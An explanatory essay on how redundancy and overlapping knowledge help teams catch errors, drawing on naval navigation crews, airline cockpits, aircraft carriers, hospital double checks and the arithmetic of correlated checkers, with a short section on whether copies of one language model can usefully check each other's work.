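# Overlapping Knowledge and Redundancy as Ways Teams Catch Errors

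## How one team member can catch another's error

People who work in crews, whether on a ship's bridge, in a cockpit or in a hospital pharmacy, make many mistakes, but their colleagues often correct them before they cause harm. This is partly because teams have redundancy, meaning more than one person can do or check the same task, and overlapping knowledge, meaning each member knows something about the others' jobs. Engineers and psychologists have studied both for decades. AI systems now fill some of the roles in such teams, which raises the question of whether redundancy and overlapping knowledge still protect against errors.

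Thomas (1991), in *International Altimetry*, retells an airline crew's report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System about an altimeter error that the second officer caught. The crew were descending over water towards a European airport. An ordinary altimeter calculates height from air pressure, so pilots must first set it to the local pressure, which some countries give in inches of mercury and others in millibars. The pressure that day was 991 millibars, but the crew had set 29.91 inches, so their altimeters read 640 feet too high. Shortly after the captain called 1,000 feet, the second officer called 300 feet from the radar altimeter, which bounces radio waves off the surface and needs no pressure setting. He or she told the pilots to break off the landing and climb, and they did. The crew later calculated that they had come within 160 feet of the water.

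An error here means an action, figure or judgement that departs from what the task called for, whether or not it causes harm. The psychologist James Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, judges actions by whether they achieve, or are on the way to achieving, "their planned consequences". By that standard, the altimeter setting was an error well before the aircraft got near the water.

In *Learning from Error*, a study of navigation teams aboard naval ships, Seifert and Hutchins distinguish between detecting an error (noticing that something is wrong), diagnosing it (working out how it came about) and correcting it. In the cockpit, the second officer detected the error, and the climb removed the danger before anyone knew the cause. The control tower at first confirmed the figure of 29.91, and the crew could diagnose the error only when a second voice on the radio gave 991 millibars.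 They could then correct the setting. The later steps all depended on detection, for which Seifert and Hutchins give four conditions: access to the error, knowledge of what is right, attention, and a suitable perspective.

The second officer knew enough about approaches to see that 300 feet was far too low, despite not flying this one. This is an example of overlapping knowledge, which is knowledge of a task held by team members other than the one doing it. The overlap is partial when each member also knows things the others do not. Seifert and Hutchins contrast it with apprenticeship, where two people do the work of one. In a navigation team, each person has a separate task, and their shared knowledge lets one correct another.

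Redundancy is the broader idea. Electropedia's *redundancy* (2015), an entry in the standard vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines it as "provision of more than one means for performing a function", and adds that the extra means can be deliberately different from the original. For teams, it means that more than one person or component can do or check the same thing, so one failure doesn't necessarily make the team fail. Two identical computers give a system redundancy, for example. A colleague who knows the job has overlapping knowledge, but provides no redundancy while not paying attention.

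### Spares, panels and checkers

Redundancy comes in several arrangements, which fail in different ways.

One kind of redundancy is a spare that takes over when the original fails, like a hospital's backup generator. A spare helps only if something detects the failure and switches to it, and only if the spare survives whatever disabled the original. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in engineering, gives the well-known example of the European rocket Ariane 5, which veered off course 39 seconds into its maiden flight in 1996. Its guidance software had produced a number too big for the computer to handle, and the computer shut down. The identical backup encountered the same number and shut down within milliseconds.

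A team can also put the same case before several judges. Downer traces this arrangement to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and taking the majority's answer as true. Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time. The majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but if all three always err together, it is wrong 20% of the time, no better than a single judge.

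The third arrangement, a doer followed by a checker, is the most common in ordinary work. A pharmacist prepares a syringe of chemotherapy, and a nurse recalculates the dose and compares the result with the pharmacist's. The checker sees the finished work and decides whether to approve it. Most of the dispute over AI in teams concerns this arrangement.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose two checkers look for the same errors and each misses a share *q* of them. If their failures are independent, meaning one checker is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the other misses it, a share *q* × *q* of the errors gets past both. With correlated failures, which engineers also call common-mode failures, a larger share gets past both.

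A single number, the correlation *r*, measures how far the misses go together. Score each checker 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The scores have mean *q* and variance *q*(1 − *q*), and their covariance is the share that both miss, less *q*². Correlation is covariance divided by variance, so, rearranging:

share that both miss = *q*² + *r* · *q*(1 − *q*)

If each checker misses 20% of 1,000 errors, then *q* = 0.2, *q*² = 0.04 and *q*(1 − *q*) = 0.16. Both checkers miss the same 40 errors when *r* = 0, 120 (40 plus 80) when *r* = 0.5, and 200 when *r* = 1, which is as many as one checker would miss alone. An independent second checker catches 160 of the 200 errors that the first one missed, and *r* is the fraction of that benefit that the team loses.

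The nuclear industry has long used the same calculation. Analysts there estimate the chance of a second human failure, given a first, with a formula from a 1983 handbook. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) restates it as *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *k* is the ordinary chance of the second failure and *a* is the degree of dependence. When both people have the same error rate, *a* equals *r*. The handbook offers five levels of dependence, and the results for checkers who each miss 20% are as follows.

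| Handbook's level | *r* | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed | Errors in 1,000 that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 20% | 40 |
| Low | 0.05 | 24% | 48 |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 31% | 63 |
| High | 0.5 | 60% | 120 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 200 |

The formula is sound, but Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for the levels, which analysts have nonetheless used unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park's own first estimates, from students running a simulated reactor, range from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. The estimates also concern successive steps by the same operator, so they are weak evidence of how independent a second person would be.

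When checkers' misses are correlated, the chance that they all miss the same error rises, and it rises by a larger factor the more reliable the checkers are. In Downer's example of the usual engineering calculation, two components that each fail with probability 0.0001 fail together with probability 0.00000001 if they are independent. A correlation of just 0.01 makes that joint probability about a hundred times larger. Two people's misses can be correlated even if they never talk to each other, because some errors are hard for almost anyone to see, an effect of case difficulty. Researchers sometimes express the loss from correlation as an effective number of checkers, which is the number of independent checkers who would all fail together as often as the actual group does.

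The correlation can also be negative, meaning that each checker tends to catch what the other misses. This can happen when colleagues know different things. Fewer than 40 errors then get through, and at *r* = −0.25 none do.

Team members whose errors are independent rarely fail together, but it can happen. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated a flight from Sydney to Darwin on which two independent data-entry errors left the take-off weight figure 10 tonnes too low, and the aircraft's tail touched the runway. Whether correlated errors do harm depends largely on how many answers have to be wrong before the job fails. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) considers two beliefs, each wrong 20% of the time. If the job fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. If it fails when either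 is wrong, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones, so sharing errors is an advantage. Checking belongs to the first case because one person catching the error is enough, so shared errors make it less reliable.

### What a checker's accuracy leaves out

When one person checks another's work, the checker's average accuracy can be a poor guide to how many errors they catch. Suppose one person completes 1,000 tasks and gets 100 of them wrong. A checker who passed everything without looking would be 90% accurate. Checker A passes all 900 correct tasks and 50 of the wrong ones. Checker B stops all 100 wrong ones, but also stops 50 correct ones. Both make the right call on 950 tasks, so both are 95% accurate, but A misses 50 errors while B misses none and causes some needless rework.

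The team needs to know the chance that the checker misses an error *given that the doer made it*. That chance multiplied by the doer's error rate is the rate at which errors escape. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance for hospitals from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), uses this calculation to show that if a second check detects 95% of errors, an error rate of 1 in 10 falls to 1 in 200.

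The 95% figure, however, applies only to particular errors in particular conditions. In one simulation listed by ISMP, a second nurse working from a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, or 80% when the checklist included a prompt to verify the patient's identity. In another simulation, of sepsis care, double checks by nurses caught every wrong vial but only 33% of errors in weight-based doses. With 33% of errors caught, an error rate of 1 in 10 falls to no better than 1 in 15.

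When a competent checker misses the doer's error, it is often because whatever misled the doer is still there. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise from the surroundings, such as a badly designed label, from those that arise within one person, such as a slip in arithmetic. A second person will rarely make the same slip, but may well misread the same label. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, written for nuclear risk analysts, Whaley and Kelly (2012) focus on the operator's understanding. They argue that a slip by someone who understands the situation does not make the next error more likely, but that a wrong understanding does, until new information corrects it. The two accounts are broadly compatible. In the cockpit, every reading that depended on the pressure setting carried the same mistake, and the information that corrected it came from an instrument that did not use the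 setting.

Adding a person or a source does not by itself add an independent check. The Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) describes a pharmacist who consulted two sources and in both misread an infant's dose of 50,000 units per kilogram as 500,000. The same person read both sources, and the pharmacy had no consistent procedure for a second person to check independently. Even a second person may not be enough. ISMP warns against holding up a syringe and a vial and asking a colleague to confirm that "this is 5 units of insulin", because the colleague hears the expected answer before checking. Whaley and Kelly likewise expect dependence between checker and operator when the checker stands beside the operator, knows and trusts them, and has no form to work through.

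Accident records cannot show how likely one team member is to catch another's error. In a review of wrong take-off figures, such as a weight of 242,000 kilograms entered instead of 342,000, the ATSB notes that nobody has to report such an error if the crew catches it before take-off. The database therefore consists almost entirely of errors that checks missed, so researchers have to observe crews at work or run experiments.

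### Several roles, one model

A language model is an AI system trained to produce text, including code. It may also act through tools. Training sets the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Running the model means giving it text, such as instructions and documents, and having it produce more. An operator can run one model many times at once, telling it to write a program in one run, review the program in another and test it in a third. These runs are called copies of the model. They have different roles, as programmer, reviewer and tester, but they all share the same parameters.

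Copies of the same model do not always give the same answer. Their instructions differ, a reviewing copy may see test results that the writing copy never saw, and most systems choose their words partly at random, so a chance error in one run may not recur in the next. But a misconception learned in training is present in every copy, whatever its assigned role. Like two nurses reading the same misleading label, copies may therefore make the same error, and the question is how often they do.

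Beaumaster and Schrater distinguish teams in which each member relies on a separate run of one model, teams in which all members rely on a single run's answer, and teams whose members use different models. A single shared answer makes *r* equal to 1 by construction, but *r* has to be measured for the other two. Checking can likewise be same-model review, which uses a copy of the model that did the work, or cross-model review, which uses a different model. A monoculture exists when many decisions rest on one model or on models that behave alike.

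### Where the disagreement lies

Seifert and Hutchins represent the view that crews catch errors because their members' knowledge overlaps, and that whoever designs a team should protect this overlap. Sceptics reply that people become less careful when others are also watching. In the experiment in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people working in pairs without individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Sceptics also hold that removing hazards improves safety more than redundancy does, as *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues. Others hold that replacing a crew member with an AI system removes the overlap, since the system may lack the person's knowledge of their colleagues' work. Their opponents hold that an AI member can be a better second checker than another human, provided that it errs on different cases.

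Four questions divide them:

1. How much should team members know in common, if too little leaves them unable to recognise an error and too much may leave them with the same blind spots?
2. Do computer programs that separate people write for the same task fail on the same inputs, even though their authors never conferred?
3. Do different language models make the same mistakes?
4. Can a model catch the errors of its own copy?

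## The case for overlapping knowledge in ship and cockpit crews

The cognitive scientists Edwin Hutchins and Colleen Seifert watched navigation teams at work aboard several naval ships. Every team did its job satisfactorily, but Seifert and Hutchins found "surprisingly high rates of error". The teams detected and corrected virtually all of these errors themselves, before a wrong position could mislead the officer directing the ship.

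Seifert and Hutchins accept that people get tired and distracted, but they think such teams err for a more basic reason. Newcomers replace experienced members who leave, and although a school can teach the separate skills, people mostly learn to work together on the job. So someone on the team is always still learning and will make mistakes. On this view, preventing errors is worth the effort, but a team also needs a way to notice the errors that remain and learn from them.

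### How a team fixes a ship's position

One person can navigate a ship alone for most of a voyage, but entering or leaving port takes a team because the calculations may be more than one person can keep up with. Hutchins describes such a team aboard the *Palau*, a helicopter transport, in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a book about how people think in their ordinary surroundings. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, summarise the routine that up to ten people used to navigate the ship through San Diego harbour, usually repeating it every three minutes.

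A bearing taker on each side of the ship looks at a landmark through a telescopic sight and reads its direction from a compass scale. This direction, called a bearing, is an angle in degrees clockwise from north, such as 227. At a signal, the two bearing takers sight three landmarks between them and report the bearings over the intercom. A recorder on the bridge writes the bearings in a log and repeats them aloud. A plotter then draws each one on the chart with an instrument like a protractor. Meanwhile, another crew member measures the depth of the water, and the navigator and an assistant supervise everyone and interpret the results.

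If a lighthouse bears 227 degrees from the ship, the ship must be somewhere on the line that runs through the lighthouse in that direction, which navigators call a line of position. Two such lines cross at a single point, which would be enough to locate the ship, but the teams always draw three. Three lines rarely meet at one point, so they usually form a small triangle, and a large error in one bearing makes the triangle visibly larger.

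Suppose the lighthouse is 2 nautical miles away and the bearing taker reads 237 instead of 227, an error of 10 degrees. The line on the chart still passes through the lighthouse but is rotated 10 degrees around it, so it misses the ship's true position by 2 × sin 10°, or about 0.35 nautical miles (640 metres). If the other two bearings are right and the three correct lines would have crossed at 60 degrees to one another, the plotter gets a triangle with sides of 0.37 to 0.45 nautical miles instead of little more than a point. A misreading of 1 degree would move the line by only about 65 metres. The plotter might take that for ordinary imprecision, but such a small error would also do less harm.

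With only two bearings, the plotter would have had no warning. Any two lines cross somewhere unless they are parallel, so the crossing could have been 0.45 miles from the ship and the chart would still have looked normal. The third line is redundant because two are enough to locate the ship, but it provides a check on the other two.

The check has limits. A large triangle is a sign that something is wrong, but the plotter cannot tell from the drawing which bearing to distrust. To find out, he or she has to ask for a bearing again or compare the corners with where the ship ought to be, given its last position and speed. Errors that affect all three bearings are harder to catch. Both bearing takers read scales that depend on the ship's gyrocompass, so if the compass is off by 3 degrees, so is every bearing. This usually still makes the triangle larger, but if the ship and the three landmarks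 lie on one circle, the three lines meet at a single wrong point and form no triangle. If the circle is 3 miles across, that point is about 0.16 miles (290 metres) from the ship's true position.

That is a correlated failure, and catching it takes a measurement that does not depend on the compass, such as water depth or a satellite position. The *Palau*'s team recorded both and periodically compared the visual bearings with other sources. Some ships also had a second team. A contributor to *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a discussion on the mariners' forum gCaptain, saw this work on US Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987 and confirms Hutchins's description. The contributor adds that people in another compartment plotted the position by radar at the same time, for comparison and as a backup if visibility dropped.

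### What it takes to notice a mistake

A large triangle is no use unless someone looks at it and understands what it means. Seifert and Hutchins drew the four conditions of detection from what they saw on the ships, and they regard all four as necessary.

Access means being able to observe an error or some trace of it. In a navigation team, much of this access comes from talk. The bearing takers report over an intercom and the recorder repeats the numbers aloud, so people who have no immediate use for a number still hear it. If the recorder silently passed the plotter a slip of paper, only the plotter could notice a mistake on it. Hutchins uses the term "horizon of observation" for what each member can see and hear of the others' work. A wider horizon lets more people catch a given error but also exposes them to more distractions from their own jobs.

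Seifert and Hutchins give a good example of the second condition, knowledge. At noon, with the ship directly west of the harbour entrance, someone asked a novice how far west to go to be back at 1600. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the entrance. A more experienced quartermaster (a sailor who specialises in navigation) was watching and objected that the ship could not reach that mark and still be back in time.

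Suppose, using invented figures, that the ship makes 10 miles an hour and is already 10 miles out at noon. The novice's mark is 40 miles out, so the ship would take three hours to reach it and four to return, arriving at 1900. The right method is to set aside the one hour needed to get home from 10 miles out and split the remaining three hours in half. The ship then sails west until 1330, turns around 25 miles out, and arrives at 1600. An onlooker who knew nothing of navigation would have seen only someone measuring a chart. The quartermaster could see that the answer was wrong and could work out which part of the method the novice already had, which is necessary for explaining the rest.

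The third condition is attention. The plotter's job largely secures it, because drawing three lines on a chart requires looking at where they cross. Other errors are caught only because crew members watch each other's work. Seifert and Hutchins noticed that each member seemed to feel responsible for every part of the process he could contribute to. A busy crew has less time to watch each other, and the stress of a heavy workload may also cause more errors. These two effects multiply. If a hard approach doubled the number of errors and also doubled the share that colleagues missed, four times as many errors would go uncaught.

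The last condition, perspective, concerns what a person takes the information to be. A bearing taker may see a bearing as only three digits on a scale, so 237 looks as plausible as 227. The plotter has to turn those digits back into a direction, and a wrong direction can look absurd on the chart. Bearing takers know what the numbers are for but have little reason to think about it while reading them, so they pass on errors they could have recognised.

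Seifert and Hutchins consider replacing the compass display, which showed only part of the scale at a time, with one that shows the full 360 degrees. Bearing takers might then keep in mind that they are reading directions, and notice an implausible number before reporting it. But a person who knows roughly what the number should be may also see what they expect. Suppose the ship has drifted off course, so that the true bearing is 237 where everyone expects 227. A bearing taker who merely reads digits will report 237, but one who thinks about directions might misread it as 227, and the plotter, who expects the same number, would not notice the error. So giving two people the same view of the task has a drawback, even when it makes each of them better at it. Seifert and Hutchins leave the choice to the designer of the particular system.

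### Why the right person tends to receive the error

On the ships, unlike in many organisations, the people who saw the results of a job usually knew that job well, because of how sailors moved up through the team. Novices started with the simplest jobs, collecting data. As they improved, they moved on to processing the data, and less skilled people took their old places. Sailors therefore moved through the jobs in the same order as a bearing did, from the telescopic sight towards the chart, so whoever received a wrong number had probably once done the job that produced it.

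This gives one person two of the four conditions. The plotter has access to the bearing taker's errors because the numbers arrive at the chart, and has knowledge of them because he or she used to read the same scale and perhaps misread it in the same ways. This knowledge helps with diagnosis even more than with detection, because anyone can see a big triangle, but a former bearing taker can guess that a colleague sighted the wrong tower or misread the scale by one mark.

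Hutchins argued that a large overlap in knowledge makes the team's work robust, according to AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of one of his earlier papers. The summary also describes a division of labour very different from the official one, because people often helped each other with their tasks.

The overlap is only partial, though. Seniors can check juniors much better than juniors can check seniors, because a plotter has usually taken bearings but a new bearing taker has never plotted. The team is therefore less protected against errors made late in the process than against those made early. Several knowledgeable people could catch a bad bearing after it is taken, but few or none could catch a mistake by the navigator.

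### The evaluator, and the uses of error

Some ships had an evaluator, who partly filled this gap. The evaluator is a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations but monitors how the team does them and how good the results are. The evaluator also pays attention to whether the computed position fits the world outside, which no one else on the team reliably does. Seifert and Hutchins compare the role with that of a ship's captain, or the senior captain in an airline cockpit, who also checks the work without taking part in it.

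Using an evaluator takes one of the team's most capable members away from the calculations. If that person helped with them instead, the team might make fewer errors but catch a smaller share of them. The better arrangement is the one with the lower product of the error rate and the miss rate. Suppose a team whose best navigator helps with the work makes 50 errors in 1,000 steps and misses 10% of them, so 5 go uncaught. If the navigator only watches, the team makes 80 errors but misses 3%, so about 2 go uncaught. If watching lowered the miss rate only to 7%, more than 5 errors would go uncaught, and the navigator would do better to help. Seifert and Hutchins add that an evaluator often notices an error much later than someone taking part in the calculation could have.

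They see a similar trade-off in how much a team should let its novices err. A team that kept beginners away from important work would make fewer mistakes at first, but it needs people ready to replace its experts when they leave. UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 6*, a study guide to the book's chapter on learning, directs students to the question of why some errors might be preferable to none. The answer in *Learning from Error* is that a mistake reveals exactly what a novice does not yet know, at the moment when an explanation is most useful. The correction may also teach people who overhear it, and it gives the person making it practice at catching errors.

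All of this depends on colleagues catching the error in time and giving an informative correction. Sometimes the novice got only a complaint or an exhortation to do better, because the person who noticed the mistake might be busy with another part of the task. Seifert and Hutchins also knew of no way to quantify these trade-offs. Designers can learn from their work which factors to weigh, but not how much of one to give up for another.

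### Airline cockpits and aircraft carriers

If the explanation is right, other crews that rarely let errors go uncaught should have similar arrangements. Hutchins looked for them in aviation. In *Distributed Cognition in an Airline Cockpit* (1996), he and Tove Klausen analysed a recording of a three-person airline crew in a flight simulator. All three could hear air traffic control on the radio, and they could see or hear much of what the others did. Hutchins and Klausen argued that this redundant access to information made the crew more robust than its individual members, because if one pilot misheard an instruction, the others had heard it too and could catch the mistake.

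Access is only the first of the four conditions, however, and crews do not always use it. In a study published by the Flight Safety Foundation, researchers observed 60 airline flights and recorded 899 deviations, 391 of which were failures in monitoring.

Aircraft carriers provide evidence on a larger scale. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) asked how a carrier launches and lands aircraft safely when its crew is young and nearly all of it turns over about every 40 months. Half the officers leave each year. The researchers followed two carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*, through training and across the Pacific.

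On an aircraft carrier, cables called arresting gear stop each aircraft as it lands. Four engines below deck absorb the pull, and the crew has to set each engine to suit the aircraft's weight for every landing. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can tear the hook off the aircraft, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll over the end of the deck into the sea. Separate teams in different compartments set the four engines by hand, so all four can be wrong together only if the tower gives a wrong instruction. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening in, and two other stations repeat the settings. The chatter is nearly incomprehensible to an outsider, but experienced crew members mostly listen for anything that departs from the routine and react to it almost at once.

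In April 1987, the *Enterprise* recorded its 250,000th such landing, after about a million settings. No recorded error in those settings had caused the loss of an aircraft. Rochlin and colleagues attribute this to the redundancy in the procedure and to the crew's "cross-familiarity with each other's jobs".

Carriers rely on overlapping knowledge partly because they have no room for spare people. An organisation on land can add a department to check another's work, but a ship has a limited number of bunks, so its backups are mostly people with some other main job. Most of the officers, and a fair proportion of the senior enlisted men, knew several tasks besides their own and could take them over in an emergency. This saves space but means each person needs more training, a drawback that Seifert and Hutchins also note in navigation teams.

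As in the navigation teams, the overlap came from the way people moved between jobs. The US Navy trains its officers as generalists and moves them on about when they have mastered a post. Rochlin and colleagues expected this to do harm, and to some extent it did, because ships were slow to accumulate experience and often lost individual improvements. But it also meant almost everyone aboard was teaching one job while learning another. A typical mid-ranking officer was trying to master his present post, train his juniors and learn about the post he would probably hold next. The researchers think the constant retraining also kept crews from growing complacent.

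Carriers also gave even the most junior sailor on the flight deck the authority, and the obligation, to halt flight operations at once if he saw danger. Superiors might later criticise his judgement, but they would not punish him for being wrong, and they often praised him publicly if he was right. Seifert and Hutchins's four conditions cover only detection, so a crew could meet all four and still crash if the person who spotted the error thought it wiser to keep quiet.

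### How well the observations support the explanation

These studies are good evidence that crews make many errors and correct most of them, and they are detailed enough to show how. Seifert and Hutchins watched real operations, took notes throughout, and recorded sound aboard three ships and video aboard one of them. Hutchins also had years of experience in ocean navigation. It is much harder to tell how much of the correction was due to overlapping knowledge rather than to other features of these crews.

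None of the studies had a comparison group. Every navigation team had overlapping knowledge and performed satisfactorily, so the researchers could not count the errors of a team without it. Seifert and Hutchins observed people navigating both alone and in teams, but *Learning from Error* gives no error rates for either. Such rates would have been hard to interpret anyway, because ships use a single navigator when the work is easy. Rochlin and colleagues describe their research as "far from complete" in comparing carriers with other organisations. *Chapter 1 for Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies of this kind looked at particular units, such as flight operations, which may not be typical of the larger organisations around them.

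The closest thing to a comparison comes from one carrier that lost two weeks of its preparation to save money. It had to finish its training during a demanding exercise at sea, and the researchers saw higher risks to crew and equipment. This fits the idea that carriers depend on continual training. But the difficulty of the exercise may also have raised the risks, and a crew gains many things from two weeks of preparation besides knowledge of each other's jobs.

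Errors that nobody catches are also hard to count. "Virtually all" means virtually all of the errors that the observers noticed. Suppose the observers noticed 100 errors, of which the team corrected 98. If neither the team nor the observers noticed a further 20, the team actually corrected about 82% of its errors. An observer who is an experienced navigator will notice more than a layperson would, but is also likely to miss some of the same errors as the crew. Errors big enough to put a ship aground would have come to light eventually, so any uncounted errors were smaller ones that did no harm that day.

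On the carriers, by contrast, crews did not document the setting errors they corrected. Experienced crew members guessed that six or seven serious errors had got through across the whole US fleet in twenty years, from which Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one in a million settings. This low rate would be the same whether crews made 10,000 errors per million settings and caught all but one, made 100 and caught 99, or made one and missed it. In the first case, it would be due almost entirely to the listeners on the intercom, and in the last, entirely to the people who set the engines. The clean record of the *Enterprise* does not help to decide between these cases, since at the fleet's average rate a ship has a better than one in three chance of getting through a million settings without a disaster.

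Several other things might explain the low rate of escaped errors. The third line of position would expose many bad bearings even to a plotter who had never taken one. Sailors who have done the junior jobs have also spent longer at sea, and that experience alone may make them better at spotting trouble. Hutchins later went back to his video recordings to see how the team adapted to disturbances. His key hypothesis in *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation* is that the team's robustness was due in part to how navigators use their bodies as they work. That is compatible with the earlier explanation, but it leaves less for overlapping knowledge to explain.

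The case for overlap is most convincing when nothing else explains how an error was caught. The quartermaster had to understand the novice's task to notice that the novice had answered the wrong question, because neither geometry nor any instrument would have revealed the mistake. The field studies cannot show how many errors would have gone unnoticed if the person who caught them had known less. To estimate this, researchers have turned to experiments in which they train the members of some teams, but not others, in each other's jobs.

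Seifert and Hutchins were cautious about calling the overlap a design. They say that such systems do not have to work this way, and that the overlap on the ships was apparently unintentional. The Navy trained sailors by moving them from the telescopic sight to the chart, and this also improved error detection. If a navy began recruiting plotters straight from a classroom, it could keep the same charts, procedures and three lines of position, but its plotters would no longer know how a bearing goes wrong.

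## The case against relying on human redundancy

The overlap on the ships was apparently unintended, but designers can add redundancy on purpose. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication and overlap in public administration, where reformers usually treated them as waste. He borrowed the engineers' argument that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts if the parts fail independently. An organisation without duplicates is cheaper to run, but a single failure can stop it from working.

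Sceptics accept this argument but doubt that people fail independently. They add that a new colleague can change how hard everyone else works, whereas a spare pump doesn't change how the first one runs.

### Why adding people can backfire

The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a more general doubt about redundancy in a 1984 book on nuclear plants and other hazardous systems. In some of these systems, parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Small failures can then combine into a disaster even though each part that fails has a backup. Perrow's central case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Emergency pumps started as designed when the main ones stopped, but workers had left valves closed in the pipes, so at first no water got through. Backups also make a system more complex, which creates new ways for it to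 fail. But according to Psych Safety's summary, *Normal Accidents*, Perrow also held that these hazardous systems owe some of their efficiency to having little slack or redundancy, and that more of both would make them safer.

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, extended these doubts to people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure, because the guards might share a hidden weakness, become less alert knowing that others were on watch, or give managers the confidence to take more risks.

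The explosion of a DC-10 airliner's tail engine in 1989 shows how a hidden common cause can defeat redundancy. The aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, but fragments of the engine cut all three. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cites the DC-10's hydraulics as the classic example of Sagan's point. The common cause can also be a person. The aviation consultants Cherry & Associates describe a test flight on which the stall-protection system activated by mistake just after take-off. Someone had fitted the switches wrongly in both of its channels, so both registered the wing's slats as retracted when they were extended. A second channel protects against a broken switch, but not against the same fitting error in both channels.

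The hidden weakness in a guard force might be a traitor. If each guard has a 1% chance of secretly helping the attackers, a force of 5 has about a 5% chance of including a traitor, and a force of 20 about an 18% chance. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that one traitor among 20 guards would do much less damage than one among 5. A larger force can also require two people to be present for critical tasks.

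Norman's example of slackening is the Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that they missed the mistake partly because there were so many of them. But if the reviewers all relied on the same faulty drawing, the crash was instead a case of a hidden common cause. The experiment in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* is better evidence of slackening, since people working in pairs found fewer failures than people working alone.

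Whether slackening cancels the benefit of an extra person depends on how much people slacken. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried multiplying by 0.85 or 0.95 instead of subtracting. If the guards succeed or fail independently and one success is enough, the force has the following chance of stopping an attack.

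| Guards | Each added guard subtracts 15 points | Each added guard multiplies by 0.85 | Each added guard multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Two guards are better than one in every column, but the effect of adding a sixth differs completely from column to column. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not think that guards become useless after the first few. He also points out that guards may try harder when there are more of them. Guards at some US plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be outgunned, and a stronger force might stand and fight. But no public data showed how strong any of these effects were.

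If one checker misses 20% of errors, two independent checkers do worse than one only if each becomes careless enough to miss more than about 45%, since 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.2. That threshold is lower if they tend to miss the same errors. In *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) similarly argue that redundant parts in engineered systems rarely fail independently, but that adding one generally still makes the system less likely to fail.

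Sagan's third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they think a system has become safer. Norman's examples are drivers who speed up because they have seat belts and workers who run a machine past its first limit because a second one will stop it, but he gives no figures for either. Another possible example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and engineers added heat-resistant putty when the seals had problems. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk because the fixes seemed to work and the shuttle kept returning. The example fits only partly because the safe returns may have reassured NASA more than the putty did.

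Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, ran a computer simulation of a guarded site and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. But the results depend on assumptions about how guards behave.

### How often pilots catch each other's errors

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) begins with an accident in August 2005, when an airliner took off from Cyprus with its cabin pressurisation set to manual. Maintenance staff had apparently left it that way. The same two pilots had three chances to catch the error, and they missed it during their preflight procedures, on the checklist before starting the engines, and on the checklist after take-off. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people aboard died.

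Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 routine flights at three airlines from the cockpit to see how common such lapses are. He noted every departure from written procedure, however minor. These are the 899 deviations mentioned earlier, about 15 per flight. Someone corrected only 18% of them. The share was 35% for deviations in operating the aircraft (111 of 314), 14% in using checklists (28 of 194) and 6% in monitoring (22 of 391). The other pilot made 63% of the corrections, so pilots caught about 11% of all deviations by checking each other.

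Some of the deviations show how pilots can perform a check without verifying anything. A pilot is supposed to call out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed this call about a third of the time, often speaking only after an automatic chime. The call is supposed to be independent of the chime, which may not sound if the crew has set the automation wrongly. In 43 other cases, a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it first, or confirmed a setting that was wrong. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots sometimes answer from memory, and sometimes look at a switch but see the position they expect.

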